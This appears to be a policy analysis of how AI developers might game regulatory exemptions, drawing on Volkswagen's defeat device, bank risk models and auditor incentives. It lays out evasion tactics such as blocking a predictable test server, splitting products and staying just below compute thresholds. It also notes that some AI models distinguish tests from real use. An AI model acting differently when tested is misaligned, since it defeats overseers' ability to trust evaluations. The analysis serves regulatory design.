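Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks that had lent jointly to the same US borrowers, using data from fifteen banks on nearly 15,000 loans and credit lines between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from appearing safe, reported lower risk. Estimates of the chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. Slides for the paper give a maximum effect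 of 20%.

Optimism alone probably doesn't explain the pattern among weak banks. The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion. The weak banks' estimates were also worse predictors of the interest rates they charged.

AI developers could also game a structural measure. If a regulator gave relief to agents with no more than five tools, a developer could qualify by replacing twenty narrow tools with one that runs any code, and the agent could then do more than before. A condition that lists the permitted actions would avoid this.

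Behn and colleagues cite an argument that simple rules can work better than sophisticated ones when regulators struggle to detect misbehaviour. However, simple rules treat different cases the same way. A requirement of "no outgoing connections" is hard to manipulate, but it would deny lighter regulation to a system with a single well-guarded connection to a pharmacy.

A regulator can also compare a claim with information the developer has its own reasons to get right, as the researchers did with interest rates. For example, it could check sales material, because a product advertised as one that "works with all your apps" probably isn't isolated.

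### Behaving well only under inspection

US regulators test a car's emissions on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers couldn't build a diesel engine that would meet the limits and still attract enough buyers. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes what they did instead:

1. The car's software compared its driving pattern with the published test sequence.
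2. If the two matched, the software ran the emissions controls fully and the car passed.
3. If they didn't match, it cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that cheated emissions tests. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some of its cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators false explanations for over 18 months. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency issued a formal notice on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening for such software.

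The cheating worked because the software could detect the test. An AI developer could exploit a predictable check on a structural limit in the same way. If the hospital assistant's nightly connection test always tried the same server, a developer could block that server's address and leave every other route open. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep changing the address or use servers that nobody could link to it.

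Unannounced visits can help catch violations that a developer would hide from a scheduled inspection, for example by having an employee unplug a forbidden cable beforehand. But they disrupt honest developers, and a hospital may reasonably refuse to let strangers into a server room without notice. Testing the product as an ordinary customer is less intrusive, but it wouldn't reveal a connection that only the developer can use.

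Behavioural claims are harder to protect from this kind of gaming. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, and investigators could look for the people who had ordered it. Some AI models already distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to, so the developer may be as unaware of the deception as the regulator. Penalties do little to deter developers from deception they didn't plan.

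### Splitting and relabelling

If a law regulated text-only systems more lightly, a developer might avoid the full duties by splitting a payment agent into two products. One company could sell a model that plans purchases and writes each one as a request in a fixed format, while its sister company sells an ordinary program that carries out any request in that format. The model only writes text and the program contains no AI, but a customer who buys both has an agent that can make payments.

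A regulator could treat companies with the same owner as one developer and judge the combined product that reaches the customer. This is harder when the companies are independent, because they may not know what each other's products can do. Making a model's supplier responsible for every program that could use the model would also penalise much useful software. Joint and several liability, which Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, would give both companies a reason to ask about each other's products.

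Business can also move to less regulated firms without deception. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) found that after capital rules tightened, banks that were short of capital kept fewer of the US corporate loans they had made, and lightly regulated lenders took over more of the market. The loans still existed, but bank supervisors had less control over them.

A simpler way to game the rules is to stay just below a threshold. A developer that planned to use 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model could use 3% less data and finish at about 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model would be almost as capable. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which limits the benefit of stopping just short of it but leaves developers less sure of their duties. Regulators could also phase duties in over a range, so that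 crossing any one line matters less.

Distillation can produce a much bigger drop in the reported figure. Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected a model, tracing back through its training, the preparation of its data and any other models that produced some of that data. The tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the material. Suppose a teacher model used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and its student used 2 × 10²⁴:

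| Accounting rule | Student's total | Compared with Aguirre's limit of 10²⁶ for "small" systems |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the student's training | 2 × 10²⁴ | 50 times below |
| Add the teacher's training | 5.02 × 10²⁶ | About 5 times above |

The same method applies to a single answer. If five models from five companies each do part of a task, the total for the answer includes the training of all five, so dividing the work doesn't reduce the total.

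The rule would be difficult to apply. A developer that distilled a competitor's model may not know how much computation the competitor used, and may not admit to the distillation. The rule also adds the teacher's full total even if the student learned from only a thousand answers, which would pass on much less than a billion would. Many web pages now contain text written by AI, so the rule could add the totals of several large models to that of an ordinary model trained on the web.

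The exception for human changes is meant to stop such chains, but a developer could pay people to lightly edit the teacher's answers and claim the chain ends there. Aguirre also leaves out models that people trained and then discarded on their own judgement. That is sensible for failed experiments, but an auditor would have to confirm that the developer hadn't used a "discarded" model to produce training data.

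### Changing the system after approval

A developer can qualify for the exemption honestly and lose the property later. In 2014, Volkswagen made its cheating more effective by updating the software in cars already on the road to use the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise an emissions test. Employees told regulators the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

The German banks' estimates also got worse after the rules changed. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new rules, but they found larger errors in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Supervisors had approved the models, but the banks' incentives changed once the estimates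 affected capital requirements. The estimates might have passed a review on the first day and still become unreliable within a few years.

Reviewing every change would be too expensive for most AI products. If a developer updates its product weekly and each review costs $200,000, the reviews cost $10.4 million a year, more than five times the value of a $2 million exemption. If only two updates a year affect tools, permissions or hosting, reviewing just those costs $400,000. But somebody has to decide which updates need review, and Volkswagen's description of its own update shows why the developer shouldn't do this alone. Software could compare the list of tools and permitted connections before and after each update and suspend the exemption if they differ. It would miss changes to any component not on the list.

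Customers can also change a system, for instance by building new scaffolding around the model. If the hospital gives its drafting assistant web search, the exemption should end for that installation, and whoever made the change should take on the duties it had lifted. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's obligations. But a hospital would struggle to test a language model for hacking skills, so it would need the developer's help or would have to leave the assistant disconnected from the web.

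A developer could exploit this rule by selling an exempt, disconnected product with a one-page guide to connecting it. The condition should therefore cover anything the developer supplies, encourages or makes easy, which would include the guide but probably not instructions that a stranger posts online.

### What the remedies cost

No remedy deals with all five routes, and each has its own drawbacks:

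| Remedy | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Fees and access to confidential systems | The verifier may depend on the developer for income |
| Random inspection | Staff, and disruption to honest developers | Inspectors can miss what they aren't looking for |
| Automatic expiry | Repeated checks even when nothing has changed | A lapse can go unnoticed until the next renewal |
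| New review after changes | Delays to useful updates | Someone has to recognise the change |
| Partial relief | Honest developers save less | Some reward for cheating remains |
| Penalties | Investigations, appeals and the risk of punishing a mistake | A company can't pay more than it has |
| Liability that survives the exemption | Insurance and legal fees | Victims have to discover the harm and prove its cause |

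How long an exemption should last before renewal depends on the price of a check. If it lasts a year and a system loses the required property at a random time, the system stays exempt for another six months on average. Monthly renewals would cut this to about two weeks, but at $200,000 per check they would cost $2.4 million a year, more than the exemption is worth. Short renewal periods make sense only for properties that software can check cheaply.

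A partial exemption reduces the reward for cheating and lets the regulator keep receiving information. If the hospital assistant's developer still has to report incidents, a report of unexplained outgoing traffic could reveal a connection that the inspector missed.

If the exemption leaves ordinary liability in place, a developer that deceives the regulator still has to compensate the people it harms. The original version of California's SB 813 would have removed much of this protection by making certification a defence against most injury claims. Keeping liability places little burden on the public and gives the developer a reason to fix problems that the exemption's condition doesn't cover. But liability works poorly for harms that victims can't trace, such as a leak of medical records that reappear years later.

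### When cheating pays

A developer considering only money will cheat if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Let *G* be the gain from cheating for a year, *i* the chance of an inspection that year, *c* the chance that the inspector notices the cheating, and *F* the penalty. Deterrence requires

*i* × *c* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose an undeserved exemption is worth $2 million a year, the regulator inspects 10% of exempt developers each year, and inspectors notice 80% of violations. A developer that cheats has an 8% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed $2 million ÷ 0.08 = $25 million to deter cheating. If the regulator inspects half of the developers, a penalty just above $5 million is enough. With 1,000 exempt developers and inspections at $200,000 each, moving from 10% to 50% raises the annual cost of inspections from $20 million to $100 million.

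A regulator can't always save money by inspecting rarely and punishing severely, because a company can lose only what it owns. For a start-up with $10 million, a $25 million fine is effectively a $10 million fine. At an 8% chance of detection, the expected loss is $800,000, which is less than the $2 million gain. Deterring the start-up would take a detection rate above 20%, so the regulator would have to inspect more than a quarter of such companies each year.

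A large company can create the same problem deliberately by putting the product in a subsidiary that owns only $1 million. Even if the subsidiary were certain to be caught, it wouldn't be deterred, because it would gain $2 million and lose only $1 million. A regulator could require a bond or insurance before granting relief, or make the parent company responsible for the fine. Aguirre's proposed personal liability for executives would also help, because a subsidiary wouldn't protect them from losing their own savings or going to prison.

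New York's hiring law is a real example of weak deterrence. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city caught 1 in 17 violations, as the state audit suggests, the expected fine would have been about $32,000. Publishing an unfavourable audit could expose an employer to a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

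Plosser and Santos apply the same principle when they recommend that banks' expected punishment exceed the cost of honest reporting. The rules they studied set no penalty for a model that performed badly.

The calculation should use the penalty a violator is likely to pay, not the legal maximum. Fortune (2017) reported that sentencing guidelines would have allowed fines of $17 billion to $34 billion for Volkswagen, but the company agreed to $4.3 billion in US civil and criminal fines. With compensation, repurchased cars and other costs, its US bill could reach $25 billion, or about $42,000 for each car sold with the software.

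That is more than a new Jetta cost, yet the conspiracy lasted nearly ten years. Those involved may have thought they were very unlikely to be caught, or expected the company's shareholders to pay. Either way, more frequent road tests would probably have deterred them better than a larger fine.

### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor that loses customers by reporting problems has a reason not to find them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

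The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with a different system for some of the plants:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

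Having a second inspector repeat the checks would suit structural claims fairly well. The inspector can repeat an attempted connection or payment, just as a second technician can measure the same chimney. Judgements about whether a model's behaviour is acceptable are harder to repeat. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules on auditing hiring tools let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. With that much discretion, two honest auditors could disagree, and a lenient one could defend almost any choice.

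Audits can also look better than they should when companies publish only the good ones. In the posted New York audits, 377 of 386 measurements were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for when one group's selection rate is acceptably close to another's. The auditors may have been lenient, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Requiring auditors to submit every result to a central register would fix the second problem.

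*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and audit whether they achieve publicly chosen outcomes. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they would still choose which one and could switch. In principle, regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because one that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

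Licensing private regulators works best when failures are frequent enough to measure. A government can count fraudulent payments and notice that one regulator's clients have more of them. Catastrophes that happen once in decades are too rare for that comparison, so a lenient regulator could keep its licence for years.

Random assignment from a central pool avoids this weakness but creates others. Few auditors have the skills to examine advanced AI systems, and some of those will have worked for the developer or its rivals. A random draw could also select someone with the wrong expertise, such as a cloud computing expert to inspect a hospital's cables. The regulator could instead draw from the auditors qualified for each kind of claim, provided there are enough of them.

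### Gaming under full oversight

Several of these examples count against ordinary regulation as much as against exemptions. Volkswagen had no exemption, and its cars had to pass the standard test. Gujarat's plants faced ordinary pollution limits and had to submit audits. Developers under full AI oversight could likewise train a model to do well on a known test, choose a friendly auditor or write a safety plan that nobody follows. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the flaws of full oversight as well as those of the exemption.

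The break-even calculation for relief counts only the harm that a wrongful exemption adds. Suppose a wrongly exempted system causes $500 million of harm on average, and relief breaks even when the added harm is $284 million. If full oversight would have prevented all of the harm, the exemption adds $500 million and relief costs more than it saves. If full oversight would have prevented only half, the exemption adds $250 million and relief is still worthwhile.

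Critics can still argue that an exemption creates an extra opportunity to cheat. A developer subject to every duty may manipulate its tests, but it has to produce records that somebody can question later. A developer with a full exemption may produce no records, and the prospect of lighter regulation could attract companies that would not otherwise have claimed their systems were isolated.

Outsiders may also find it harder to expose a false claim. The researchers in West Virginia could drive Volkswagen's cars on public roads without the company's permission, but outsiders can't test a machine in the hospital's server room without the hospital's. A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring exempt developers to give independent researchers a working copy of the product and by protecting employees who report a hidden connection. The researchers would still need the hospital's permission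 to check that its installation matched the copy.
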